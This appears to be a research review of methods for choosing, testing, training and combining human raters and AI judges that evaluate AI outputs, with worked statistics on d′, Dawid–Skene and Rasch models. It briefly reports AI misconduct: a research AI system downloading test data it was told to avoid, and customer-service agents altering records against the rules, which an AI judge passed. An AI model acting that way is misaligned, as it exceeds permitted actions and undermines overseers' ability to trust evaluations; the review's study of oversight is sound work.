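Anthropic used a quicker method for its early assistant, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It invited experienced US workers from Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site, to chat with its models and pick the better of two replies. Roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of the data. The researchers evaluated these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They guessed that good writers would also be good judges, and writing was easier to check than judgment.

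The researchers later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' on about 320 pairs. They agreed about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. If every pair had a right answer and both sides made independent mistakes, each could have been right about three-quarters of the time, so the 37% disagreement isn't the crowdworkers' error rate. The replies that crowdworkers chose often included web links that didn't work, which is clearer evidence of a problem. Anthropic hadn't expected them to do much fact-checking, but they could have checked a link with one click.

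### Selection in 2025 and 2026

Many recent projects ask raters to judge professional work, and they rely heavily on credentials to choose them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from 44 occupations. The experts who wrote the tasks needed a strong résumé and at least four years' experience, and had 14 years on average. They had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI recruited more people from the same occupations to compare the models' work with a professional's. These graders agreed with each other 71% of the time.

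*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) required its evaluators to have board certification in psychiatry, at least two years of practice after certification, and at least ten hours a week with patients. It also excluded anyone who had published on AI in psychiatry in the past two years, in case they expected particular results. Other projects select raters who know AI. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a test of Russian-language models, chose experts who used language models and knew the basics of how developers train them. Both policies are reasonable, because raters familiar with AI may be better at anticipating its mistakes but may also have opinions about whether it works. Testing applicants could show which effect is larger.

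Some projects add a trial. *AgenticVBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on video editing, accepted 20 of about 50 candidates after screening them with portfolios, a short video interview and a calibration exercise. *Xpertbench* (2026) required at least three years' practical experience, and a senior specialist then reviewed each person's trial work. Trials come closer to measuring skill than a résumé does, although a senior specialist's review mostly measures whether the candidate works the way the specialist would.

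*SafeMed-R1* (2026) required its 160 physicians to be able to identify wrong options, errors of logic, and misleading content. This is the right skill to require, but the paper leaves the details of how the requirement was applied to internal documents. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) likewise says that OpenAI chose its 108 physician raters through a "multi-step process" and refers readers elsewhere for the details. Readers need such details to judge the raters. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of dangerous knowledge, asks developers to state how many graders they used, what qualifications the graders had, and how they were recruited.

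Some studies choose raters to represent a population rather than for their skill. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used a polling company to recruit nationally representative samples of adults in five countries, to learn which answers people preferred. Screening for skill would have made these samples less representative.

Suppliers also advertise a move away from credentials. Sacra's *Measuring Human Judgment for AI Safety*, an investor-research page based partly on an interview with a Prolific executive, predicts that laboratories will pay for people who catch subtle mistakes, whatever their job title. This forecast comes from people with an interest in the market, and it isn't evidence of how well anyone measures the skill.

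### What the filters reward

People earn credentials through knowledge and persistence. Requiring one is a sensible first filter when most people couldn't recognize an error, such as a wrong drug dose. But a developer can't use a credential to choose among people who all have it.

Writing tests reward fluency and effort. *Cicero* (2018), a study of crowdworkers who debated their answers, examined an earlier suggestion to select workers whose written justifications were more complex than average. It found no significant correlation between complexity and accuracy on a task about extracting facts from text, after the researchers had improved the workers' training and screened out those who failed a quiz. The quiz may have removed the weakest workers, which would make any correlation harder to see. Still, the result suggests that a writing test adds little information once an applicant has passed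 a test of the task. Writing samples are also less informative now that applicants can ask a chatbot for one.

Attention checks test whether raters read the instructions. A typical check tells the rater to pick a particular answer, and anyone who picks another was probably clicking without reading. A careful rater can pass these checks without knowing anything about the subject.

Questions with known answers can reveal more. In Liu, Cai and colleagues' *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), such questions revealed raters' behavior better than instructed checks did. The paper argues that these "golden questions" should look like ordinary items and have answers that are nearly certain. One of its models shows why certainty matters. Suppose a rater makes an effort on a share θ of the items and picks at random between two answers on the rest. If an attentive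 rater gives the expected answer with probability p, then

P(expected answer) = θ · p + (1 − θ) / 2

When p is 95%, a rater who always tries gives the expected answer 95% of the time, and one who tries half the time gives it 72.5% of the time. When p is 60%, the rates are 60% and 55%, so telling the raters apart would take far more questions.

Golden questions are good at finding people who don't try. But if 95% of attentive people get a question right, it can hardly distinguish an excellent rater from an average one. A developer who wants to find the best raters needs harder questions too.

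### How agreement rewards a shared error

Comparing raters with each other or with an answer key is standard practice, according to *Users as Annotators* (2025). Coyne points out that when designers supply the key, the test measures how closely raters match the designers' judgment. If the designers are wrong about a fact, the test selects people who make the same mistake.

Suppose researchers write an answer key for 100 outputs, 50 of them flawed. They mark 15 of the flawed outputs as sound because they don't notice that each contains a convincing reference to an article that doesn't exist. Applicants P and Q both flag 30 of the other 35 flawed outputs and wrongly flag 5 of the 50 sound ones. P misses the invented references, as the researchers did, but Q looks them up and flags 12 of the 15.

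| | Applicant P | Applicant Q |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the key | 90% | 78% |
| Verdicts that are actually correct | 75% | 87% |
| d′ according to the key | 2.49 | 1.71 |
| Actual d′ | 1.53 | 2.28 |

*Safe RLHF* (2023) required its raters to match at least 90% of the researchers' answers. That cutoff would accept P and reject Q. The paper acknowledges part of the problem, warning that aiming for complete agreement could introduce the research team's own biases.

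Using other raters' verdicts as the answer key doesn't solve this if most of them share the error. An Anthropic crowdworker who tested every link and rejected replies with dead ones would often have disagreed with colleagues who didn't, and a filter based on agreement would have penalized the more careful rater.

### Building a test

A better test starts with a written standard, because raters who apply different standards can look as if they differ in skill. Examples help make the standard clear. In *Eye of Judgement*, experts collected texts that were obviously good, obviously bad or hard to judge, and wrote short instructions on how to reason about the hard ones.

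The developer then collects flawed and sound outputs from current models. Older outputs would test for mistakes that newer models no longer make, and raters' cues can stop working when the model changes, as happened to one of the people who were good at recognizing AI writing. The best flawed items are real errors that someone has confirmed, for example by running the program or looking up the dose. The sound items should answer similar requests at a similar length. Some sound items should be clumsily written and some flawed ones fluent, so that nobody can pass by judging style.

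Next, at least two people who know the subject should check each verdict without seeing each other's answers. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of a medical test for AI, pairs of physicians judged whether AI models' replies met written criteria. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, and a further review settled the disagreements. If every item has a right answer and the physicians' mistakes were independent, this implies each physician was right about 86% of the time. When both agreed, their shared verdict would then be wrong less than 3% of the time. Keeping only the items they agreed on would make the answer key much more accurate, but it would discard about a quarter of the items, probably including many of the hardest.

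The test should contain roughly equal numbers of flawed and sound outputs. An even split gives the most precise estimate of d′ for a given number of items, as long as the rater's two error rates are similar.

### Giving the test

Raters may try harder when they know they are being tested, so it is better to mix the seeded items into ordinary work. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) made an early proposal to do this with summaries that experts had already rated, and to discard data from raters whose ratings differed too much from the experts'. The items have to be hard to recognize. Patwardhan and colleagues removed models' names from the files in their study, but graders might still have recognized a model by stylistic habits, such as the frequent em dashes in OpenAI models' writing.

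Seeded items can also change how raters work. Epping and colleagues' participants flagged more healthy cells when half of the seeded cells were cancerous. If only one item in 20 is seeded, an even mix of good and flawed seeded items will hardly affect raters' sense of how common flaws are. But a rater would then have to review 8,000 items to complete 400 seeded ones.

Raters also need a way to say that they are unsure, but it shouldn't replace their verdict. Handwriting examiners and novices once took a test that allowed "inconclusive" as an answer:

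| | Right | Wrong | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 73% | 4% | 23% |
| Novices | 80% | 12% | 8% |

If we count only right answers, the novices did better. If we leave out the inconclusive answers, the examiners did better, at 95% against 87%. If we count each inconclusive answer as half right, the two groups are about equal. A developer can avoid this problem by asking every rater for a verdict on each item and asking separately whether there was enough evidence to decide. The developer can then calculate d′ from the verdicts and still learn which items need a second opinion.

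A comparison group of novices shows whether a test measures expertise. People with no training have correctly answered many questions on some of the proficiency tests for fingerprint examiners, so a high score on those tests is weak evidence of expertise. In a harder test, 44 examiners and 44 novices each judged 24 difficult pairs of prints. The examiners recognized 77% of the matching pairs and the novices 70%, but the novices also declared a match for 52% of the non-matching pairs, compared with 12% for the examiners. With a match as the signal, d′ was about 1.9 for examiners and 0.5 for novices. A test with only matching pairs would have hidden most of that difference.

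Finally, the developer should retest the top scorers on fresh items, since some will have been lucky. All of them should get the same new items, because a few easy ones can distort a comparison. In simulations of a 24-item fingerprint test, adding three easy pairs to a second round produced a statistically significant improvement more than half the time, although nobody had improved.

### How many items?

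The precision of d′ depends on the hit rate H, the false-alarm rate F, and the numbers of flawed and sound items. If φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, then approximately

(standard error of d′)² = H(1 − H) / (flawed items × φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (sound items × φ(z(F))²)

A rater who flags 80% of flawed outputs and 20% of sound ones has a d′ of 1.68. The table shows how precisely a test would measure this d′ and how much two such raters' scores could easily differ by chance.

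| Items of each kind | Standard error of d′ | 95% range around 1.68 | Gap that two equal raters would exceed 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.8 to 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.1 to 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 1.4 to 2.0 | 0.4 |

The balance between flawed and unflawed items also matters. A test with 100 items, only ten of them flawed, would have a standard error of 0.48, which is larger than with 20 flawed and 20 unflawed items.

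These errors are large compared with the differences that a developer might hope to find. Beck's data on carbon figures were consistent with a standard deviation in skill of up to about 0.25 d′ units. If the real spread is near that, even a 400-item test won't reliably rank two typical raters correctly.

A hierarchical model makes better use of noisy scores. It assumes that raters' true skills cluster around an average, estimates that average and the spread from everyone's results, and pulls each rater's score toward the average. In the simplest version,

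estimate = average + w × (score − average)

w = variance of true skill / (variance of true skill + standard error²)

Suppose the average d′ is 1.68 and raters' true skill has a standard deviation of 0.3. A rater who scores 2.48 on 20 items of each kind gets an estimate of 1.92, because most of the lead over the average is probably luck. The same score would give an estimate of 2.10 after 50 items of each kind and 2.33 after 200. This correction can change the ranking, since a rater who scores 2.20 on 200 items of each kind gets an estimate of 2.10, which is higher than the first rater's 1.92. The model can also adjust for some raters getting harder items. It will underrate an exceptional newcomer at first, but more results will raise the estimate.

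Short tests are more useful for choosing a group than for ranking individuals. If skill varies as in this example and a developer hires the top fifth of a large pool, a perfect test would raise the average d′ by 0.42. A test with 20 items of each kind would raise it by about 0.23, one with 50 by 0.30, and one with 200 by 0.38. The shortest test therefore gives more than half the benefit of a perfect test, with a tenth as many items as the longest.

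That matters when each verdict takes a long time. Graders in Patwardhan and colleagues' study averaged more than an hour per comparison. At that pace, a test with 20 items of each kind takes a full working week, and one with 200 of each takes ten weeks. Few developers would pay for that, so for long professional tasks they may have to settle for a short test followed by seeded items spread over months of work.

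### Planted errors, leaks and doubtful answers

Confirmed errors from real models are scarce, so developers may want to plant some themselves. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) show the difficulties of doing this in *DiscoveryAgent*. They planted errors in a research paper that an AI system had written about its own work, and gave eight people an hour to find them. All eight had the paper and its code, and four could also question an AI "audit agent" with access to the full record of the research.

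| | Problems reported | Reports that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and code only | 21 | 1 |
| With audit agent | 33 | 14 |

The audit agent seems to have helped a lot, though the groups were tiny. Of the 54 reports, 39 matched no planted error. Some of these may have been false alarms, and others may have been real mistakes the AI made on its own. Counting only matches gives no credit for finding unplanted mistakes, and nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate without checking those 39 reports.

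The planted errors misrepresented results in the code or the research records. But in the most serious real failure that Queen and colleagues discovered during the project, the system downloaded test data it had been told to avoid. A rater who is good at spotting misreported figures may not think to look for that.

Errors that people write for a test can also differ from those that models make. Anthropic's researchers wrote a fluent explanation of US elections with subtle mistakes, and their reward models strongly preferred it to an honest "I don't know". The researchers suspected this was partly because the reward models had learned only from AI-generated text. Human raters might also find planted errors easier or harder to spot than real ones. That would matter little if raters ranked in the same order on both kinds, which a developer can check by including some of each in the test.

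Leaked test items are a more practical problem. *MultiProSE* (2025), a project in which people labeled Arabic texts for propaganda and emotion, mixed 100 texts with known labels into each round and discarded work that scored below 70%. It also told people when they got a known text wrong. That feedback helps them learn, but it also reveals which texts are test items. If a rater who flags 60% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones learns the answers to a fifth of the items, those rates become 68% and 8%, and d′ rises from 1.53 to 1.87. That gain is larger than the standard deviation in skill assumed above, so even a small leak could decide who gets hired. Developers can limit the damage by using each item only a few times, but then they need a steady supply of new ones.

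The hardest problem in testing raters is that nobody may be sure of the right answer to the most difficult items. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyzes 29,511 cases in which physicians, usually two per case, judged whether an AI's reply met a medical criterion. They disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. The physicians passed 77% of the replies, and two raters who passed that share at random would have disagreed on only 35%. For replies about when to send someone to emergency care, where a mistake could be deadly, the physicians disagreed on 25.8%.

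A test developer can drop the disputed items. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives the example of a biology test whose designers discarded five questions because two expert checkers disagreed. This is a good way to protect the score from a faulty answer key, but the remaining items may be too easy to identify the best raters. The developer could instead keep the disputed items in a separate section, leave them out of d′, and see how raters handle them.

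The developer can also ask raters to say where the flaw is and how they know. In the earlier example, applicant Q appeared to raise 17 false alarms when scored against the faulty key. If Q had written "this article doesn't exist" next to 12 of them, a reviewer could have confirmed it within minutes, corrected the key, and hired Q. Checking these explanations takes extra work, so it makes sense to start with flags where several otherwise accurate raters disagree with the key. That would miss mistakes that only one rater catches, so it also helps to check a random sample of the other flags.

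### Scoring raters without an answer key

When no key exists, developers can still check whether a rater's verdicts are consistent. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed an index for this, based on a statistical idea of William Cochran's, and it is known as the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index, or CWS. Their reasoning is that an expert must be able to tell different cases apart and must also judge the same case the same way twice. The rater grades a set of items, then grades them again later without knowing that they are repeats. The index is

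CWS = variance between grades of different items / variance between repeated grades of the same item

Raters score low if they give everything nearly the same grade, which makes the top of the fraction small, or if they grade at random, which makes the bottom large.

Suppose two raters each grade the same four answers twice on a scale from 1 to 10. The first grades them on correctness. The second favors confident writing, and in this set the worse answers sound more confident.

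| | Rater who checks correctness | Rater who rewards confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 8, then 7 | 2, then 2 |
| Second best | 6, then 7 | 4, then 4 |
| Third best | 4, then 3 | 6, then 6 |
| Worst answer | 2, then 3 | 8, then 7 |
| CWS | 23 | 92 |

With the usual variance estimates, the second rater scores four times as high but gets the order exactly backwards. Tone is easier to judge consistently than correctness, which takes effort and leaves room for doubt. A rater who graded only by word count would give the same response the same grade every time and get an infinite score. CWS therefore measures how reliably a rater applies a standard, not whether the standard is right. Choosing raters by CWS alone could favor those who rely on simple, misleading cues.

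A low score is more informative if the items really differ. It can help rule out raters on questions where experts can't agree on an answer key. But even a careful rater can score low when nearly all the items have the same flaw. This could have happened to the psychiatrist who wanted explicit disclaimers in the mental health replies.

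## Can raters be trained, and how should their verdicts be combined?

A developer can train its raters or combine several raters' verdicts on the same output. The training raters need depends on the mistakes they make. A rater's threshold for calling an output flawed is fairly easy to move. Epping and colleagues moved raters' thresholds just by changing the share of cancerous cells among the seeded items, and developers can also tell raters how common flaws are or pay them more for each flaw they catch. These methods don't help raters who can't tell flawed outputs from sound ones. Those raters have to learn new cues, and a training study must measure both hits and false alarms to show that they have.

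### Learning to spot AI-generated images

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the clearer successes in training raters. Thirty-two US intelligence analysts each judged whether 40 images were real or AI-generated, took a 30-minute lesson, and judged 40 more. In the lesson, an expert went through 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones, pointing out signs such as malformed hands, waxy skin and inconsistent shadows. The real images had flaws too, such as blurring from compression, to teach analysts not to treat every oddity as proof of AI.

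Analysts' sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.36, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). Their threshold (c) for calling an image AI-generated fell slightly, by 0.12, but this change wasn't statistically significant.

Kamali and colleagues also report that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, mainly because analysts got better at recognizing real images. This seems to be a mistake. Half the analysts saw one set of images before the lesson and another after it, and the other half saw the sets in reverse order. The 9 points are the difference between the two groups' improvements. But both groups took the lesson, so subtracting one improvement from the other cancels the lesson's effect and leaves the difference in difficulty between the sets. Averaging the two improvements gives an overall gain of about 5.5 points, with gains of about 8 points on AI-generated images and 3 on real ones. These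 figures fit the changes in d′ and c, which the team did calculate by averaging.

No group judged both sets without a lesson, so practice on the first 40 images may explain part of the gain. Analysts with no experience in digital forensics started least accurate and improved most, by 9.2 points, compared with 2.0 for those with more than a year's experience. Each group had only about ten people, and a group that did badly at first by chance would also appear to improve.

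In an earlier training study that Kamali and colleagues review, people got almost 20 points better at spotting fake faces but 5 points worse at recognizing real ones. They probably became both better at telling the two apart and more inclined to call any face fake. In another study they review, a written checklist of signs without example images made no significant difference, so examples may matter more than the list of signs.

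The study shows that half an hour of examples can raise sensitivity when there are visible cues to learn, such as a sixth finger in a fake photograph. Judging AI behavior is a different task from spotting AI-generated images, because a wrong drug dose, for example, looks just like a right one.

### Lessons and warnings about AI

Lessons about AI in general have done less for people's judgment of its answers. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian high school students eight math puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT. Half the answers were wrong. Before starting, 19 of the students read a text on how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it well. The others read only a short introduction. If a wrong answer is the signal, the group averages give:

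| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the full text | 51% | 37% | 0.37 | +0.15 |
| Read the introduction only | 44% | 19% | 0.73 | +0.51 |

Only the increase in rejected right answers was statistically significant. The text seems to have made students more suspicious of everything ChatGPT produced, without helping them find its mistakes. The sample is too small to show that their sensitivity fell.

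A longer lesson with practice went better. In Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues' *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), 76 French pupils aged 13 to 15 took a two-hour workshop in which they practiced checking a chatbot's answers. Two days later they solved science problems with a chatbot, as did 40 pupils who hadn't attended. Each problem came with a suggested prompt they could use, and half of these prompts left out necessary information. The trained pupils were somewhat better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones (d′ of 0.53 against 0.28), but neither this difference nor the difference in bias was significant.

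The two groups differed more in what they did next. After accepting an incomplete prompt, trained pupils asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Their verdicts on the chatbot's answers also depended more on whether the prompt had been complete. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mostly taught pupils to act on problems they had noticed, which would help raters who see a flaw but let it pass. But the school assigned whole classes to the workshop rather than individual pupils, and 27 pupils who attended it missed the test, so the groups may have differed from the start.

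Warning raters takes less effort than teaching them, but the evidence on warnings is mixed. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people classify images with advice from a pretend AI that became less accurate partway through. They told some participants to stay skeptical and review each piece of advice. These participants did no better than those given neutral instructions and, if anything, did worse.

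In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people sorted samples of dark and light cells with help from an AI that always got one kind of sample wrong. In the first phase, people who had been warned copied the error about as often as people who hadn't (32% against 35%). In a second phase, warned people made the same error 15% of the time, compared with 24% for unwarned people and 6% for people who had never had the AI's help. A warning may therefore do more to stop people from learning an AI's mistakes than from accepting them in the first place.

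None of these studies trained people to find realistic flaws in AI answers by giving them feedback on many examples, which is the training Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expertise would suggest. A developer could show raters outputs already confirmed to be flawed or sound, tell them the right verdict and the reason after each one, and then test them on new outputs.

### What a flag is worth

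Even good raters make mistakes, so developers often ask several people to judge the same output. Counting votes treats every flag as equally strong evidence, which is wrong when raters have different thresholds for flagging.

A verdict's strength is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the rater gives that verdict on flawed outputs as on sound ones. Rater A, who flags 90% of flawed outputs and 40% of sound ones, and rater B, who flags 60% and 10%, have the same d′ of 1.53. But the likelihood ratio of A's flag is 90/40, or 2.25, and that of B's is 60/10, or 6. B's flag means more because B flags only when the signs of a flaw are strong. A accepts only when those signs are weak, so A's acceptance divides the odds of a flaw by 6, while B's divides them by only 2.25.

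If the raters' errors are independent, we can multiply the ratios:

odds of a flaw after the verdicts = odds before × ratio for A's verdict × ratio for B's verdict

At a base rate of 10%, the odds before anyone has looked are 1 to 9. The four possible pairs of verdicts then give:

| Verdicts | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 13.5 | 60% |
| Only A flags | 1 | 10% |
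| Only B flags | 1 | 10% |
| Both accept | 0.074 | 0.8% |

When A and B disagree, the chance of a flaw is the same as before either of them looked, because their thresholds are equally far from neutral in opposite directions. With other raters, a disagreement would usually raise or lower that chance.

A developer still has to decide how to act on these probabilities. Rejecting an output when either rater flags it would catch 96% of flawed outputs but also reject 46% of sound ones. Rejecting only when both raters flag it would catch 54% and reject 4%. Both rules have a d′ of about 1.85, so the second opinion raises sensitivity under either rule, and the choice between them sets the threshold.

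### Shared errors

When we multiply the ratios, we assume that the two raters' verdicts are independent among flawed outputs and among sound ones. Suppose instead that A flags every output that B flags, because both notice the same odd phrases, while their individual rates stay the same. Then 60% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones receive both flags, so two flags multiply the odds of a flaw by 6 instead of 13.5. The chance of a flaw is then 40%, the same as after B's flag alone, instead of the 60% we would calculate by assuming independence.

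One way to measure the loss is to ask how many independent raters would be as informative as the panel. If k raters' errors have an average correlation of r, a common approximation is

effective number of raters = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Averaging the verdicts of ten raters whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.2 reduces error about as much as averaging 3.6 independent raters. Hiring more raters can't raise that number above 5, which is 1/r, where r is the correlation. Training all the raters on the same examples could make each one more accurate but also increase the correlation between their errors, so a developer should test the panel's combined verdicts as well as each rater's.

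### Dawid–Skene

Likelihood ratios require hit and false-alarm rates, which a developer can measure with seeded items. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates these rates from the raters' verdicts alone. It works because accurate raters tend to agree with each other more than inaccurate ones do, as long as their errors are independent.

For outputs that are either flawed or sound, the procedure is:

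1. Make a first guess at the chance that each output is flawed, usually the share of its raters who flagged it.
2. Using these chances as provisional truth, estimate the base rate and each rater's hit and false-alarm rates.
3. Using the new rates, recalculate the chance that each output is flawed by multiplying likelihood ratios, as in the example of A and B.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

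In step 2, an output with a two-thirds chance of being flawed counts as two-thirds of a flawed output and one-third of a sound one.

Suppose three raters with independent errors judge 1,000 outputs, half of them flawed. Two are strong raters, who flag 90% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones. The third is weak and flags 60% and 40%. If the verdicts come out in exactly the expected proportions, the estimates develop like this:

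| | Each strong rater: hits, false alarms | Weak rater: hits, false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 80%, 20% | 72%, 28% |
| Second estimate | 85%, 15% | 65%, 35% |
| Final estimate | 90%, 10% | 60%, 40% |

The first guess makes the weak rater look too good, because that rater's own vote was counted in determining the true answer. Each round gives that rater's vote less weight.

In this example, the final verdicts are the same as a majority vote's, but the developer gets a better idea of how far to trust each one. If both strong raters flag an output and the weak one accepts it, the chance of a flaw is 98%. If the strong raters disagree and the weak one flags it, the chance is only 60%, although two of the three raters flagged the output in both cases. The verdicts can differ from a majority vote's when one rater is much better than the rest. For example, a flag from someone with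 rates of 95% and 5% outweighs acceptances from two people who each have rates of 70% and 30%.

The method needs at least three raters. With two, there are five unknowns (the base rate and two rates for each rater), but the four possible pairs of verdicts give only three independent proportions. With three, there are seven unknowns and seven independent proportions.

Even then, every solution has a counterpart that swaps the labels "flawed" and "sound" and turns good raters into terrible ones, and the verdicts fit both equally well. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to AI judges, chooses the version that agrees better with the majority. This is sensible if most raters do better than chance, but the method then can't detect when most of them are wrong.

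Combining verdicts fails worst when raters make the same errors. If four of five raters never check references, they will agree that answers with invented references are sound. Dawid–Skene will rate these four as skilled because they agree, and count the fifth rater's correct flags as false alarms. It may then give the fifth rater less weight than a plain majority vote would.

The basic method also assumes that a rater is equally accurate on every item of the same kind. Hard items break this assumption because several raters get them wrong together. The method needs a lot of data, too. *AGORA* (2026) introduces a method that learns how reliable each judge is and shares evidence between related scores. Dawid–Skene needed several times as many items to match its accuracy. Like Dawid–Skene, though, *AGORA* learns only from the judges, so it inherits any bias they all share.

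Seeded items are the best protection. A developer can set them to their known verdicts in step 1 and prevent the algorithm from changing them. This distinguishes the correct solution from one with the verdicts reversed, and it shows when most raters are wrong about the kinds of flaw the seeded items include.

### Adjusting scores for severity

When raters give scores instead of accepting or flagging, an output's average depends partly on who happened to score it. Education researchers have long had this problem with essay graders, and often use a many-facet Rasch model to correct for it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply the model to AI outputs. It describes the odds of a rater giving a score of k instead of the next score down:

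log odds = quality of the output − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − size of the step to k

Suppose an average rater choosing between a 4 and a 5 for a summary is equally likely to give either. A rater one unit more severe, making the same choice, would give the 5 only 27% of the time. The model estimates each rater's severity using outputs that more than one rater scored, then estimates the quality that best explains each output's scores. The size of the steps between scores can vary by rater, which allows for people who rarely use the ends of the scale.

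Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analyzed scores from 15 trained raters who had judged news summaries for OpenAI on a seven-point scale for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. Three raters were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe. One of the severe raters also stood out for keeping to the middle of the scale.

Adjusting for these habits changed the ranking of the 19 sources of summaries. But part of the change also appeared in a simpler model that didn't adjust for raters, so that part can't be due to severity. The researchers also fitted the model to each source separately, so a rater's estimated severity could differ between sources. There was no independent measure of quality to show which ranking was right.

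The Rasch model fails if raters' work doesn't overlap enough. If one rater scores only system X and gives it an average of 4, and another scores only system Y and gives it an average of 6, Y may be better or its rater may be more lenient, and we can't calculate which from their scores. Developers can avoid this by giving raters some outputs in common and having each rater score more than one system.

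The model also doesn't correct for poor judgment. A rater who scores at random can still have average severity. The adjustment assumes that each rater's severity is stable, but the psychiatrist who was strictest about disclaimers was the most lenient about harm. Severity is also measured relative to the other raters, so if they all overrate confident writing, its adjusted scores will still be too high.

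### Weighting by confidence

Raters usually know more than their verdicts convey, and confidence ratings can capture some of that extra knowledge. In its research agenda, AISI treats it as an open question whether AI training would improve if developers gave less weight to verdicts that raters are unsure of, or to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

In signal detection terms, each level of confidence has its own likelihood ratio. The rater who sorted outputs into "fine", "doubtful" and "flawed" called 60% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones "flawed", so that verdict multiplies the odds of a flaw by 6. A "fine" verdict divides them by 6. "Doubtful" was equally common for both kinds of output, so it should have no weight, rather than count as half a flag.

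Comparing confidence between people is riskier. Suppose one rater says "certainly flawed" about 40% of flawed outputs and 4% of sound ones, while another says it about 60% and 40%. The first rater's verdict multiplies the odds that an output is flawed by 10, and the second's by only 1.5. Russell and colleagues' inexperienced readers could barely recognize AI writing, yet they were nearly as confident as the experts, so weighting by stated confidence would have given their guesses almost as much weight as the experts' judgments.

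Developers should therefore use seeded items to measure how often each rater is right at each level of confidence. More levels mean fewer items at each one, so two or three are probably enough for most tests. A hierarchical model, like the one for ranking raters on short tests, can keep a few lucky answers from giving a rater far too much weight.

### AI judges

Developers increasingly have AI models do the rating. The same measures apply to them, and they show large differences between judges.

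*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on analyzing microscope images and used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge their work. The judge checked the work against a long list of specific requirements, such as choosing a suitable tool. An expert cell biologist checked 20 of the runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. On the 922 items that both decided, the judge passed 27% of those the expert failed and failed 7% of those the expert passed.

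If the expert's verdicts are taken as correct, the judge had a d′ of about 2.1 and a c of about +0.43, so it told failures from passes well but was lenient. The figures imply that about a quarter of the items were failures. At that base rate, a c of about +0.5 would maximize accuracy, which counts misses and false alarms equally. The judge's leniency was therefore close to ideal for accuracy, but a developer who most wants to avoid missing failures would need a stricter judge.

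The verdicts came from a single expert, who judged the agents' methods rather than their results. Across the 20 runs, scores based on those verdicts had essentially no correlation (−0.03) with the accuracy of the results, so a judge could match this expert perfectly and still be no help in finding wrong results.

Im's *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes a much worse judge. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, read 2,160 transcripts of AI agents handling airline and retail customers' requests, and passed or failed each one. Two people labeled 120 of them. Weighting these to represent the whole set, Im estimates that the judge wrongly passed 39.9% of all conversations and wrongly failed 1.8%. People would have failed about 43%, so the judge caught only about 8% of the failures, while failing about 3% of the successes. That gives a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly +1.6.

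This judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked twice about the same conversation, but that consistency was not evidence of accuracy. In 11 of the labeled conversations, the agent had changed a customer's records when the rules forbade it, for example by canceling a reservation that wasn't eligible. The judge passed all 11, with or without the rules. A simple program caught all 11 by checking for changes in tasks that called for none, but it needed those tasks to be identified in advance.

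The strongest model that Im tried as a judge passed six of the 11 conversations that the agent had mishandled. When given the rules, it failed all 11, but it also failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly. Much of that change seems to come from a stricter threshold.

The two studies differ in too many ways to show why one judge did so much better. Claude Sonnet 5 is a far stronger model than GPT-4.1 mini, and it answered narrower questions. A judge asked "Did the agent check its output against the original image?" can look for specific evidence, but one asked "Did this conversation succeed?" has to work out what could have gone wrong.

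A panel of AI judges is less reliable than its size suggests because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges who agreed would have been right 99.99% of the time.

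The best single model matched the panel on the main set and beat it on two others. Picking the best model after seeing the results slightly overstates its performance, but its lead on one of those two sets was 6.5 points. Dawid–Skene and similar methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. For the human annotators, the same formula gave between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, more than Kohli estimates any number of such models could provide.

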